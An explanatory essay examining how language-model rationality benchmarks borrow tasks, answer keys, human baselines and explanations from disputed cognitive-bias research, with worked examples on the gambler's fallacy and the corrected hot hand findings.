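# Do rationality benchmarks for language models inherit disputed findings from research on human bias?

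## What does a rationality benchmark borrow from human psychology?

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text in reply to text. A rationality benchmark is a fixed set of problems used to measure how closely such a model's judgments and choices follow logic, probability theory or decision theory. Psychologists devised many of these problems decades ago to expose errors in human judgment, and benchmark designers have since copied or adapted them for models.

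Some of the human findings have since been challenged. Several effects did not reappear when other researchers repeated the experiments. A statistical correction reversed the finding that basketball players have no "hot hand". For a number of problems, psychologists and philosophers still disagree about which answer is right. Whether any of this affects a model's score depends on what the benchmark's designers took from the original study and what they want the score to measure.

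### The heuristics and biases programme

Much of the material comes from the heuristics and biases programme, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the 1970s. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people judge probabilities and quantities using a few heuristics, or mental shortcuts, which work well most of the time but fail in predictable ways. When people use the representativeness heuristic, for example, they judge how likely a thing is to belong to a class by how much it resembles the class. Tversky and Kahneman compared heuristics to the way people judge distance by eye. Closer objects usually look sharper, so sharpness is a fair guide to distance, but people who rely on it overestimate distances in haze, and that characteristic error shows which rule they are using.

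In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, subjects read a short personality sketch and estimated the probability that it described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the sketch came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that it came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the evidence by a factor that expresses how strongly the evidence favours one side. The sketch was the same in both conditions, so that factor was too, and the odds on "engineer" should have been about 5.44 times as high in the first condition (7/3 divided by 3/7). But subjects in both conditions gave practically the same estimates. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people were judging how much the sketch resembled a typical engineer, which does not depend on the make-up of the group.

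Without Bayes' rule, the similar numbers from the two groups of students would need no explanation. Bayes' rule is a normative standard, a rule that determines which answer to a task is correct. Such standards come from logic, probability theory or expected utility theory. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a normative standard, meaning that the errors lean one way instead of scattering as careless slips would. The term does not refer here to unfairness towards social groups. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines bias in language models in almost the same way, as a systematic and reproducible deviation from the correct answer in tasks where one can compute that answer.

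The inference can therefore be wrong because the standard may not suit the task, or because something other than the proposed shortcut may have caused the departure from that standard.

### A fair coin after five heads

The gambler's fallacy is expecting a streak to reverse despite knowing that the outcomes are independent. Tversky and Kahneman traced it to representativeness. After a long run of red at roulette, black seems due because it would make the sequence look more like what people expect of chance.

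Farmer, Warren and Hahn (2017), in *Who “Believes” in the Gambler’s Fallacy and Why?*, asked 118 students and staff at the University of Manchester how they would bet on a fair coin that had just landed heads five times. Eighty per cent would bet on tails. When asked which outcome was most likely, three quarters of those who had bet on tails said that heads and tails were equally likely. Only about a fifth of the whole sample both bet on tails and believed that tails had become more probable. This difference matters when marking the answers. Betting on tails breaks no rule of probability or expected utility, because with a fair coin it is exactly as good as betting on heads, but saying that tails has become more probable is an error about probability.

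For *Biased probability judgment* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009), interviewers asked a representative sample of 1,012 people aged 16 and over in Germany to imagine a fair coin that had landed tails, tails, tails, heads, tails, heads, heads, heads, and to give the probability of tails on the next toss. The researchers used equal numbers of heads and tails so that respondents would not doubt that the coin was fair. The correct answer is 50 per cent, and 60.4 per cent of respondents gave it. Another 21.1 per cent gave a higher figure, consistent with the gambler's fallacy, 8.8 per cent gave a lower one, and the rest did not know.

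*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) is one of the papers that tested language models with the coin question. The researchers asked each model to imagine 150 tosses of an unbiased coin, suppose that the last toss was a head, and give the probability of a tail on the next. They also asked for a confidence rating, a short explanation, and whether the reasoning was more intuitive or more analytical. They sent this entire prompt, the text to which the model responds, 100 times to each model and treated each reply as coming from a separate participant.

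A model can reply differently to the same prompt because it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The sampling temperature sets how random the choice is. Huang and colleagues ran their tests at zero, where the model always takes the most likely continuation, while Bini and colleagues used 0.5. The models in such studies have usually also gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with suitable replies. It teaches a model to answer a question when it might otherwise just continue the text. Instruction tuning can also change bias scores. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Itzhak and others in which it amplified certain biases.

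Bini and colleagues scored each reply as "rational" if it matched the normative standard, "human-like" if it was wrong in the way that most people in earlier studies had been wrong, and "other" if it was neither. On the coin item, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2023 or 2024, gave the rational answer 100 times out of 100. The paper's table lists this result under "gambler's fallacy", but the item mentions only one head. It leaves out the streak that is supposed to tempt people in laboratory studies, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how those models would have handled five heads in a row.

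### Task, answer key, human baseline, explanation

The coin's history contains four separable things that a designer can take over.

The task is the set-up and its wording. Psychologists call a standard task that many studies reuse a paradigm, and the name of one bias often covers several paradigms. For the gambler's fallacy, researchers have asked people to bet, to state a probability, and to invent a sequence of coin tosses that looks random. People who invent sequences alternate too often between heads and tails, and psychologists have long read this as a sign of the fallacy. Yet Farmer and colleagues found no difference in alternation between people who stated the fallacy outright and people who did not. GPT-4's results also differ between tasks. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) reports that GPT-4 generated coin flips with the too-short runs typical of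 the gambler's fallacy, but GPT-4 answered Bini and colleagues' direct question correctly every time. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but nobody can say whether GPT-4 commits the gambler's fallacy without specifying the task.

An answer key is the response that a benchmark marks as rational for a given item. For a question about a fair coin, the key is a number that anyone can derive. Other keys are looser. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026), a model shows the planning fallacy if it predicts unrealistically short completion times, and the normative response relies on records of past performance. Even the coin question's key depends on the word "fair", so a designer who copies the item without that word has a key that no longer fits the question. *BayesBench* (2026) has three versions of its coin-flip instructions, one with a fair coin, one with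 a coin of unknown bias, and one that doesn't specify. After five heads, the probability of a sixth is 1/2 if the coin is fair. If the bias is unknown, the five heads are evidence about the coin, and the probability is 6/7 if every degree of bias was equally likely at the start.

The human baseline is the figure from human studies that researchers compare with a model's score. In the Manchester and German results, the share of people who count as showing the gambler's fallacy is 80 per cent if one counts bets and about 20 per cent if one counts stated beliefs, so the baseline depends heavily on which figure researchers choose. The "human-like" bin also rests on the assumption that the typical human answer is wrong, but in the German sample the most common answer to a question very close to the benchmark item was right.

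The last part a benchmark borrows is the explanation for the effect. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) borrows all four parts. It takes its gambler's fallacy questionnaire from a 2016 study of problem gambling, scores it by accuracy, draws human figures from the published literature, and describes cognitive biases as "mental shortcuts often used to reduce cognitive load". It is hard to see what cognitive load would be for a language model, and the same paper lists freedom from fatigue among the differences between models and people.

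Even for people, the representativeness explanation is disputed. Farmer and colleagues defend a rival account based on how often patterns appear in short sequences. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, heads-heads-heads-tails turns up at least once about 75 per cent of the time, and four heads in a row only about 48 per cent of the time. A person with a short memory who has seen only modest stretches of tosses is therefore more likely to have seen a streak of three heads end in tails than continue to a fourth. The researchers tested this account by showing everyone the same 200 tosses, cut into blocks of 100, 10 or 5. Afterwards, people who had seen the longer blocks produced sequences closer to real chance, while those who had seen blocks of five did not change reliably. Representativeness gives no reason to expect that pattern. Neither account can be applied to a language model without further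 evidence. Huang and colleagues suggest instead that models may pick up shortcuts embedded in the human writing they train on, but a wrong answer to a coin question would not confirm that hypothesis.

### Three kinds of dispute

Critics of a finding may doubt that people show the effect at all. Researchers usually test this with a replication, which repeats the study, typically with a larger sample and a plan fixed in advance. Tversky and Kahneman themselves reported that experienced research psychologists put too much faith in small samples and overestimated how well such results would replicate. An effect can also appear under some conditions and not others. In one coin-flip experiment analysed in *Losses and External Outcomes Interact to Produce the Gambler’s Fallacy*, 38 of 46 participants predicted a reversal after a streak that had coincided with a run of their own wrong guesses. Of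 the 36 who saw the streak without a run of wrong or right guesses, 22 predicted a reversal, which is within the range of chance.

A failed replication does not by itself make a benchmark's answer key wrong. If a very large replication found that nobody commits the gambler's fallacy, the human baseline would be wrong, and there would be no error for representativeness to explain in this case. One half would still be the correct answer, because it follows from the task's stipulation of a fair coin and independent tosses, without relying on any fact about people.

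A different objection is that people behave as described but are not mistaken about the world. Whether it is an error to expect a streak to end depends on the process that produced it. If someone draws balls without replacement from an urn with equal numbers of red and blue, a blue is more likely after three reds. This objection does not apply to the coin problem, whose facts are stipulated. It can apply to claims about real basketball players, as it did in the dispute over the reversal of the hot hand finding.

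People can agree on the behaviour and the facts but still disagree about the correct response. They may dispute which rule applies or what the question means. The best-known example is the Linda problem, which asks whether a woman described as a former student activist is more probably a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. A benchmark that marked a bet on tails as irrational would also be open to the objection that the correct response is disputed.

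### Judging a model and comparing it with people

How much each dispute matters depends on the purpose of the test. A bank that wants sound probability estimates from a model cares about the normative standard. A social scientist who wants models to stand in for survey respondents cares about how closely they resemble people, mistakes included. A model that always answers "50 per cent" would be a poor substitute for the German sample, in which four in ten people did not give that answer.

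*Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) compares coin flips by several models separately with true randomness and with human behaviour. Llama-3 produced heads in all 660 flips at temperatures from 0 to 1.0, where chance would give about half. People also favour heads, and over 80 per cent of the sequences they make up begin with it, but they go on to produce tails as well. Llama-3 therefore failed to match chance, and it also failed to match people because it exaggerated their bias. The flips at temperature zero deserve little weight in either comparison, because at that setting even the slightest preference for heads produces heads every time.

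If a supposed human bias fails to replicate, a benchmark can no longer use it to test whether a model behaves like people, but it can still compare the model's answers with the rational norm. If the answer key is wrong, the rationality score is meaningless, though one can still ask whether the model's answers are distributed like human ones. If the human behaviour turns out to have fitted the facts, a model that shares it is still human-like, but the behaviour should no longer be called a bias.

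Some benchmarks use the same prompt to test whether a model answers like a person and whether it reasons correctly. The sample survey prompts in Zhou and colleagues' paper begin with the instruction "Please act like a participant in this survey", but for tasks with a right answer, the scoring gives credit for that answer and uses human performance as the benchmark. A model that followed the instruction faithfully would reproduce common human mistakes and lose marks for them, so a low score alone can't show whether the model reasoned poorly or imitated people well.

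## Which human experiments do current benchmarks use, and how do they score them?

In *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3* (2023), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave the model what Huang and colleagues describe as a full battery of psychological experiments. Later that year, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported that human-like intuitive behaviour and reasoning biases had emerged in large language models "but disappeared in ChatGPT".

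Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer, fit that report. In one question, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. The test-taker must say how long it took to cover half the lake. The tempting answer is 24 days and the correct one is 47. Zhou and colleagues give the human score as 0.21 out of 1. All six models in their most recent comparison, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1, scored 1.00.

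In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' figure, which counts right answers. Malberg and colleagues measured how much rewording a question changes a model's answer, and a model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

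### Marking answers right or wrong

Zhou and colleagues' benchmark has six domains: psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and collective rationality. The researchers convert each test result to a scale from 0 (least rational) to 1 (most rational). Where a question has a right answer, the score is usually the share of answers that match the key. For example, their card-selection task asks which cards one must turn over to check whether a rule holds. Three of its six questions are abstract, and the other three concern social rules such as a minimum drinking age. On the abstract questions, GPT-4o scored 0.33, which corresponds to one right answer out of three, while o1 scored 1.00 and humans scored 0.19.

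Other tests in the benchmark have no right answers. On the Self-Reflection and Insight Scale, a model rates statements such as "I frequently examine my feelings" from 1 to 6, and a higher total counts as more rational. Psychologists who use the scale assume that people are somewhat aware of their own habits of mind, but it is unclear what a model's agreement with these statements would measure. Malberg and colleagues faced the same problem with a questionnaire about socially desirable behaviour. They removed 17 of its 33 statements, which concerned emotions, thoughts and real-world interactions, because these did not apply to language models.

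Zhou and colleagues also report overall cognitive science scores of 0.58 for people, 0.68 for GPT-4o, 0.77 for o1 and 0.79 for DeepSeek V3. Each score equals the unweighted average of the 17 rows in the paper's table, four of which are self-ratings. The deductive reasoning row has 100 questions and the abstract card problem row has three, so one card problem affects the overall score about 33 times as much as one deduction question. GPT-4o solved two fewer card problems than o1, which accounts for roughly two fifths of o1's overall lead over it.

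Averaging also assumes that the rows measure roughly the same thing. The belief-bias items, which test whether people accept a bad argument because they believe its conclusion, go back to a 2015 paper by Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov subtitled "Evidence against one-factor theory of rationality". Zhou and colleagues cite the paper as a source of items but do not discuss that evidence. They find that models which score well in one domain tend to score well in others, and this gives some support to an overall score. But their larger models generally did better, so the correlation may reflect overall ability more than a common trait of rationality.

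In game theory, most of the main experiment's 20 models, released between 2022 and 2024, scored below the human figure of 0.72. Google's text-bison scored 0.78, and the small model ChatGLM2-6B scored 0.36. Models earn credit in this domain for defecting in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and in the collective domain for cooperating in an endlessly repeated one.

*STEER* (Raman, Amouval and colleagues, 2024) starts from economic theory rather than a list of human errors. It defines 64 "elements of rationality", ranging from transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C) to reasoning about several players in a game. GPT-4 Turbo used hand-written templates to generate 24,500 multiple-choice questions, each with exactly one correct option, for 49 of the elements. Familiar human biases appear under names such as "Avoidance of Sunk Cost Fallacy" and "Avoidance of the Endowment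 Effect", which presuppose that the human behaviour is an error.

Raman and colleagues ask for a specified kind of answer when theory gives no single recommendation. The best move in a game may depend on what the other players will do, so a question can ask explicitly for a Nash equilibrium strategy, one of a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. This makes the answer key hard to dispute, but the score then measures only whether a model can identify the equilibrium, and the model might still not play it. Zhou and colleagues test what a model chooses by having copies of it play the games against each other, but they have to assume that the equilibrium move is the rational one.

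STEER's report card lets the user choose the subject areas, the difficulty and the scoring rubric. One rubric can reward the best decisions and another can reward human-like ones, biases included. If a model avoids the sunk cost fallacy in 90 questions out of 100, it scores high on the first rubric but may score low on the second. Having separate rubrics is much better than using a single rationality score for distinguishing how well a model decides from how closely it resembles people.

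Raman and colleagues tested 14 models. GPT-4 Turbo did best throughout, but at the harder levels, starting with questions about the best response to an opponent's move, it did no better than guessing. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) could not reliably beat guessing overall. GPT-4 Turbo had also written the questions. Two human validators judged 98.54 per cent of a large sample to be valid, which is good evidence that the questions make sense, but it can't rule out that a model scores higher on questions it phrased itself.

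### Measuring how far an answer moves

Each of Malberg and colleagues' tests has a control version and a treatment version. In one anchoring test, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company must decide how much of a budget to spend on promoting a new service on social media. The control version asks for an allocation between 0 and 100 per cent. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87 per cent, and then asks the control question. Nobody can say what the correct allocation is, but any systematic difference between the two answers shows that the 87, which came from a number generator, had an effect.

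In its most common form, the score is

m = k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ is the answer to the control version, a₂ is the answer to the treatment version, and k is either 1 or −1, depending on which direction counts as biased. Suppose a model rates a department 6 out of 7 after reading that 90 per cent of its clients are satisfied, and 4 out of 7 after reading that 10 per cent are dissatisfied. With k = 1 the framing score is (6 − 4)/6, or 0.33. A score of 0 means that the wording made no difference, and a negative score means that the answer moved the opposite way from the human bias.

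Because of the division, equal shifts get different scores depending on where they start. A fall from 7 to 5 scores 0.29, while a fall from 2 to 1 scores 0.50, though it is half as large. On the percentage scale, a fall from 10 per cent to zero gets the maximum score of 1. A model will therefore look more biased on a test where its answers cluster near the bottom of the scale than on one with the same shifts near the top.

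Malberg and colleagues also ran a simulated model that picked options at random. Its average score was zero, as expected without a systematic tendency. But the researchers compare models by their average absolute score, which ignores the sign, and on that measure the random model scored 0.54 while the 20 real models scored between 0.32 and 0.41. For random answers to score so high, the researchers must take the absolute value of each test's score before averaging, so inconsistency raises the average just as bias does. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the other models rated least biased may just have answered more consistently.

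The signed averages for individual biases are more informative. Anchoring averaged 0.39 across the models, ranging from −0.05 for WizardLM-2 7B to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku. Framing averaged 0.41. The highest average was 0.54, for information bias, the tendency to ask for more information even when it could not change the decision. Two biases had strongly negative averages. On average, the models preferred change to the status quo and preferred to sell investments that had lost value, whereas people are said to hold on to them.

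Some of the paired tests still depend on an answer key. In the loss aversion test, a model chooses between a sure gain of *a* and a gamble with equal chances of winning λ*a* and losing *a*, where λ is greater than 2. The two versions differ only in the order of the options, so a model that consistently takes the sure gain counts as loss averse. Malberg and colleagues justify this by saying that the gamble pays more on average, but its expected value, (λ − 1)*a*/2, exceeds *a* only when λ is greater than 3. At λ = 2.5, a model that consistently takes a certain $100 over a gamble worth $75 on average maximises expected value, but the test would count it as biased.

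Any such flaw can travel, because benchmark designers also borrow from each other. Huang and colleagues built CogBias, which appeared in April 2026, from four existing datasets, one for each family of biases:

- Judgment uses Malberg and colleagues' 30,000 tests.
- Information Processing uses CoBBLEr, where a model compares two texts and may favour one because of its position.
- Social uses BBQ, a set of ambiguous stories that test for stereotypes about social groups, which is a different sense of "bias" from the one at issue here.
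- Response uses BiasMonkey, a set of opinion questions whose options can appear in different orders.

Agreement between CogBias and Malberg and colleagues on judgment biases would therefore be weak confirmation.

For the Judgment family, Huang and colleagues count an answer as accurate if it matches the model's answer in the control condition. A model that makes the same mistake in both conditions would get a perfect score. This measures consistency, but it does not meet the paper's definition of bias, which requires a computable correct answer.

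The headline results also use a different measure for each family. Answers to the Judgment tests shifted between control and treatment by an average of −4.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, −7.7 for Llama 3.3 70B and −2.7 for Qwen2.5 72B. These are averages of signed shifts, so movements in opposite directions cancel. Presentation order decided 30, 56 and 66 per cent of the three models' comparisons respectively. The models correctly replied that the answer could not be determined for 83 to 91 per cent of the ambiguous stories. They picked the first option on 77 to 79 per cent of the opinion questions, against 36.8 per cent by chance. Huang and colleagues rank the families from most to least biased and suggest that the ranking reflects the models' architecture, but their own warning that one cannot compare magnitudes across families is sounder than the ranking. The rest of the paper is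 about reducing these biases by changing a model's internal activity.

### Counting answers labelled as biased

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) used a fixed label for each answer. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios covering eight biases: anchoring, availability, confirmation, framing, interpretation, overattribution, prospect theory and representativeness. They filled the gaps in each scenario with 25 different sets of names and numbers, and presented each result at five levels of detail. Testing 45 models, some at several temperatures, produced 2,887,500 responses. All of these responses come from the same 220 scenarios, so a mistake in one scenario repeats in all 125 prompts made from it.

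The researchers class each response as biased, unbiased or unrelated to the question, and a model's "bias resistance" score is one minus its share of biased responses. A model that gives 30 biased, 60 unbiased and 10 unrelated responses scores 0.70, because unrelated responses count the same as unbiased ones. The reported range of 17.8 to 57.3 per cent refers to each model's average share of biased responses across the eight biases. OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest share, followed by GPT-4.1 at 17.9 per cent, and the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B had the highest.

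Without a control version, the score depends entirely on which answer is labelled as biased. Sometimes the label is enough. One of the paper's illustrations offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11 per cent mortality rate and one with an 83 per cent success rate. The first surgeon's patients survive 89 per cent of the time, so preferring the second on these figures is a mistake. In another illustration, a statement that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates comes before a question about the state's population. An estimate in the hundreds of thousands counts as anchoring, since the true figure is over 20 million. But a model that had no idea of Florida's population might give the same estimate without the anchor, and telling the two cases apart would require a control question.

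Knipper and colleagues' example of representativeness bias is harder to defend. One of two people is an electrician and the other is a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, the other dress trousers and a shirt, and the question is which of them is the therapist. Knipper and colleagues mark choosing the person in the shirt as biased because, they say, both are equally likely to be the therapist. But the clothes are evidence. Suppose that half of electricians wear overalls and half wear smart clothes, while 1 per cent of therapists wear overalls and 99 per cent wear smart clothes. Bayes' rule then gives odds of 0.5 × 0.99 to 0.5 × 0.01, or 99 to 1, that the person in the shirt is the therapist. The real proportions will differ, but the two people are equally likely to be the therapist only if clothing is unrelated to occupation. Models had lower average resistance to representativeness than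 to any of the other seven biases, but some of the answers marked as biased may be correct inferences.

More detailed prompts generally raised the scores. Average resistance to bias rose from 0.610 with the barest prompts to 0.655 with the most detailed, and resistance to availability bias rose from 0.722 to a peak of 0.871. The more detailed prompts often told the model to be "objective", "accurate" or "fair", so part of the gain may come from asking for a rational answer. But overattribution (blaming someone's character for behaviour that may have an outside cause) became more common as detail increased.

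The newest models in the five papers' main results are among the 45 that Knipper and colleagues tested, which include GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from the first half of 2025. CogBias appeared a year later, but the three models in its main experiments date from 2024. None of these scores shows how models released in 2026 would perform.

### Where the items come from

How a team chooses which biases to test affects how many disputed findings its benchmark includes. Malberg and colleagues started with a published chart of 188 cognitive biases and ranked them by how many publications on management and decision-making Google Scholar found for each. They kept the top 30, after replacing two duplicates and three biases that they could not test on a language model. This method favors well-known biases, and a paper that attacks a finding adds as much to the count as one that supports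 it.

Of the three teams in the table below, only Knipper and colleagues mention replication as a criterion. They excluded biases that were "not yet robustly replicated", that were special cases of a broader mechanism, or whose causes could not apply to a language model. For the first group, they cite a 2004 paper by Peter Ayton and Ilan Fischer on the hot hand fallacy and the gambler's fallacy. For the second, they cite Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark includes both the gambler's fallacy and the conjunction fallacy.

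The table lists widely used paradigms, the human studies each team cites for them, and any later dispute the team mentions. For Knipper and colleagues, it covers only the main text of the paper.

| Paradigm | Human study cited | Later dispute mentioned? |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Zhou and colleagues: Bruine de Bruin and others (2007). Malberg and colleagues: Fuenzalida and others (2021). Knipper and colleagues: Tversky and Kahneman (1981) | No |
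| Anchoring | Malberg and colleagues: Mochon and Frederick (2013). Knipper and colleagues: Tversky and Kahneman (1974) | No, though Malberg and colleagues cite a paper on the rationality of anchoring for another purpose |
| Availability | Zhou and colleagues: Lichtenstein and others (1978), by way of Erceg and others (2022). Malberg and colleagues: Tversky and Kahneman (1973), MacLeod and Campbell (1992). Knipper and colleagues: Tversky and Kahneman (1974) | No |
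| Confirmation bias | Zhou and colleagues: Rieger and others (2022). Malberg and colleagues: Snyder and Swann (1978), Beebe and Pherson (2011). Knipper and colleagues: Wason (1960) | No |
| Loss aversion | Zhou and colleagues: Stango and Zinman (2019). Malberg and colleagues: Ert and Erev (2013). Knipper and colleagues: Kahneman and Tversky on prospect theory | No; Malberg and colleagues call it "well-established" |
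| Endowment effect | Zhou and colleagues: Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), by way of Franciosi and others (1996). Malberg and colleagues: Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) | Only that Malberg and colleagues note several proposed causes |
| Sunk costs | Zhou and colleagues: Bruine de Bruin and others (2007). Malberg and colleagues: Staw (1981) | No |
| Base-rate neglect | Zhou and colleagues: Erceg and others (2022) | No |
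| Conjunction fallacy | Zhou and colleagues: Burgoyne and others (2023) | No |
| Card selection | Zhou and colleagues: Ragni and others (2017), Erceg and others (2022) | No |
| Gambler's fallacy | Zhou and colleagues: Leonard and Williams (2016) | No |

Many of the studies in the middle column came after the experiments that first reported the effect. Bruine de Bruin and others, Erceg and others, and Burgoyne and others gave people batteries of bias tasks to compare individuals. Research of this kind generally treats the answer key as settled, so a benchmark designer who takes an item from one of these batteries can easily miss a dispute about the original experiment.

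Some benchmark papers cite sceptical sources but don't use them in their arguments. The anchoring paper in the table is *Burn-in, Bias, and the Rationality of Anchoring* (2012), by Falk Lieder, Tom Griffiths and Noah Goodman. Malberg and colleagues cite it only as an example of research on anchoring in artificial intelligence. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2000 article on the "rationality debate" in psychology when they introduce thinking styles, but they don't discuss the debate or cite Gerd Gigerenzer, one of the best-known critics of the heuristics and biases programme. CogBias's reference list has at least three works he wrote or co-wrote, including a 1995 paper with Ulrich Hoffrage on how a change of format improves people's probability judgments, but the main text discusses none of them.

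Malberg and colleagues report a disagreement about risk compensation, the tendency to behave more riskily after a safety measure comes in. They cite a review that found the effect in some settings but not others, and they add that it may be rational economic behaviour. In their test, a model gives the probability of taking a risky option before and after a new regulation makes it safer, and a higher probability afterwards counts as bias. Someone who takes a risk more readily because it has become smaller would also count as biased.

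## Does the hot hand reversal undermine tests of beliefs about streaks?

Most basketball fans, players and coaches believe in the hot hand, the idea that a player becomes more likely to score after a run of successes. In *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985), Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky looked for the effect in shooting records, did not find it, and called the belief a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". They attributed it to the misconception behind the gambler's fallacy, that random sequences alternate more than they actually do. People who expect this see an ordinary run of hits and conclude that the player has become hot. Psychologists and economists largely accepted this account for thirty years, until a statistical correction reversed the result.

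### The Cornell experiment

Gilovich and his co-authors examined shots by nine Philadelphia 76ers in home games and free throws by nine Boston Celtics. Games are a poor test for a hot hand because defenders have good reason to guard a player more closely once he starts scoring. The main evidence came from an experiment with 26 players from Cornell University's men's and women's teams. Most of them took 100 undefended shots from a distance at which they could expect to make about half.

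The researchers compared each player's success rate after three or more hits in a row with his or her rate after three or more misses in a row. The averages were 49 and 45 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant by a standard test. Almost everyone assumed that the two rates should be equal on average if a player's chance of scoring never changes.

### Three flips of a fair coin

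Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that this assumption is wrong. Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times and writes down the result of every flip that comes straight after a head. There are eight equally likely sequences:

| Sequence | Recorded flips | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | undefined |
| TTH | none | undefined |
| THT | T | 0 |
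| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Two sequences give nothing to record. The average share over the other six is

(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12

or about 42 per cent. Yet the coin is fair, and four of the eight recorded flips in the table are heads. The average falls below one half because each sequence counts once, however many flips it contributes. HHH supplies two of the four recorded heads but has no more weight than THT, which supplies a single tail.

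Miller and Sanjurjo call this streak selection bias. They proved that it affects any finite sequence of three or more independent trials with a constant chance of success, apart from a few trivial cases, such as when the streak is so long that only the last trial could follow it.

The bias is larger for longer streaks. Suppose the person records only flips that follow five heads in a row. If a recorded flip is a head, the next flip is recorded too, but after a tail, recording stops until another five heads appear in a row. A run of exactly five heads contributes one recorded flip, a tail, so its share of heads is 0. A run of six contributes a head and a tail, for a share of 1/2, and a run of seven gives 2/3. Half of all runs that reach five heads stop there. If every sequence contained exactly one such run, with room for it to end, the shares would average 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31. A sequence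 of 100 flips often contains more than one, which reduces the bias slightly, and Miller and Sanjurjo put the expected share at about 0.35.

### The corrected basketball data

This bias affects the comparison in the Cornell experiment twice, because it lowers the success rate after hits and raises the rate after misses. If a player takes 100 shots, each with a 50 per cent chance of going in, the success rate after three straight hits is expected to be 8 percentage points lower than the rate after three straight misses. A player whose two rates are equal is therefore streakier than chance would predict.

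Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figure, allowing for the number of shots and the player's overall success rate. Across the 25 players who had streaks of both hits and misses, the average difference rose from 3 to 13 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.7. After the correction, 19 of the 25 showed better shooting after hits than after misses. For comparison, the gap between the median and the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season was 12 percentage points.

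They also checked the result without calculating a correction, by shuffling each player's hits and misses and comparing the real sequence with the shuffled ones. Streak selection bias affects both in the same way, so it can't explain a difference between them. This test also showed significant evidence of a hot hand.

Correcting for the bias moved the results from other shooting data in the same direction. In a 2013 replication by Avugos and others, Olympic players took only 40 shots each and shot 2 percentage points worse after hits than after misses. The bias is −20 points in sequences that short, so the corrected difference is about +18. Miller and Sanjurjo found a difference of +8 points for 33 contestants in the NBA's three-point contest. Two experiments had only six and eight shooters, but each shooter took at least 540 shots. The differences were +7 and +4 points, respectively.

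The estimates are smallest where each player took the most shots, which is a reason not to treat 13 points as the general size of the hot hand. Miller and Sanjurjo argue that, if anything, their figures are too low, because a player can make three shots in a row by luck, so the shots that follow a streak include ordinary shots as well as "hot" ones.

### Objections to the reversal

Gusfield (2018), in *Hot Hands, Streaks and Coin-flips*, criticized how The New York Times reported the correction in 2015. One article falsely said that in a purely random situation a hit would be followed by another hit less than half the time. Gusfield explained the mistake with an example about bathrooms. Suppose houses with more than 30 bathrooms average 32.5, and all other houses average 2.7. Averaging those two numbers suggests that a typical American home has more than 17 bathrooms, because it gives a few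 mansions the same weight as millions of ordinary houses. Likewise, averaging the proportion of heads followed by heads across sequences of four coin flips gives 40.5 per cent, even though exactly half of all heads that have a flip after them are followed by another head.

Gusfield was right about the newspaper, but he also wrote that Miller and Sanjurjo understood the point. Their correction still holds because Gilovich and his co-authors calculated one difference for each player and weighted the players equally, which gives an average that is too low. Miller and Sanjurjo report similar results when they pool all the players' shots.

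The small amount of data is a more serious worry. David Ritzwoller and Joseph Romano re-examined the controlled experiments in a 2022 paper and found clear evidence against randomness for only one Cornell player. They argued that researchers would need much larger data sets to measure the effect well. The average does not depend entirely on one person, since it falls only from 13 to 11 points without the man who had the largest corrected difference, 56 points. But the full average has a standard error of 4.7 points, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 22 points. Some individual figures are almost useless. One man's corrected difference of −33 points is based on only three shots after a run of hits, and he missed all three.

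Later work has not settled the size of the effect. *Can the hot hand phenomenon be modelled?* (2023) uses a statistical model in which a team switches between unobserved hot and cold phases, and infers the phases from the team's made and missed shots. *Randomization Inference* (2024) returns to the Cornell data as an example of how to test for randomness.

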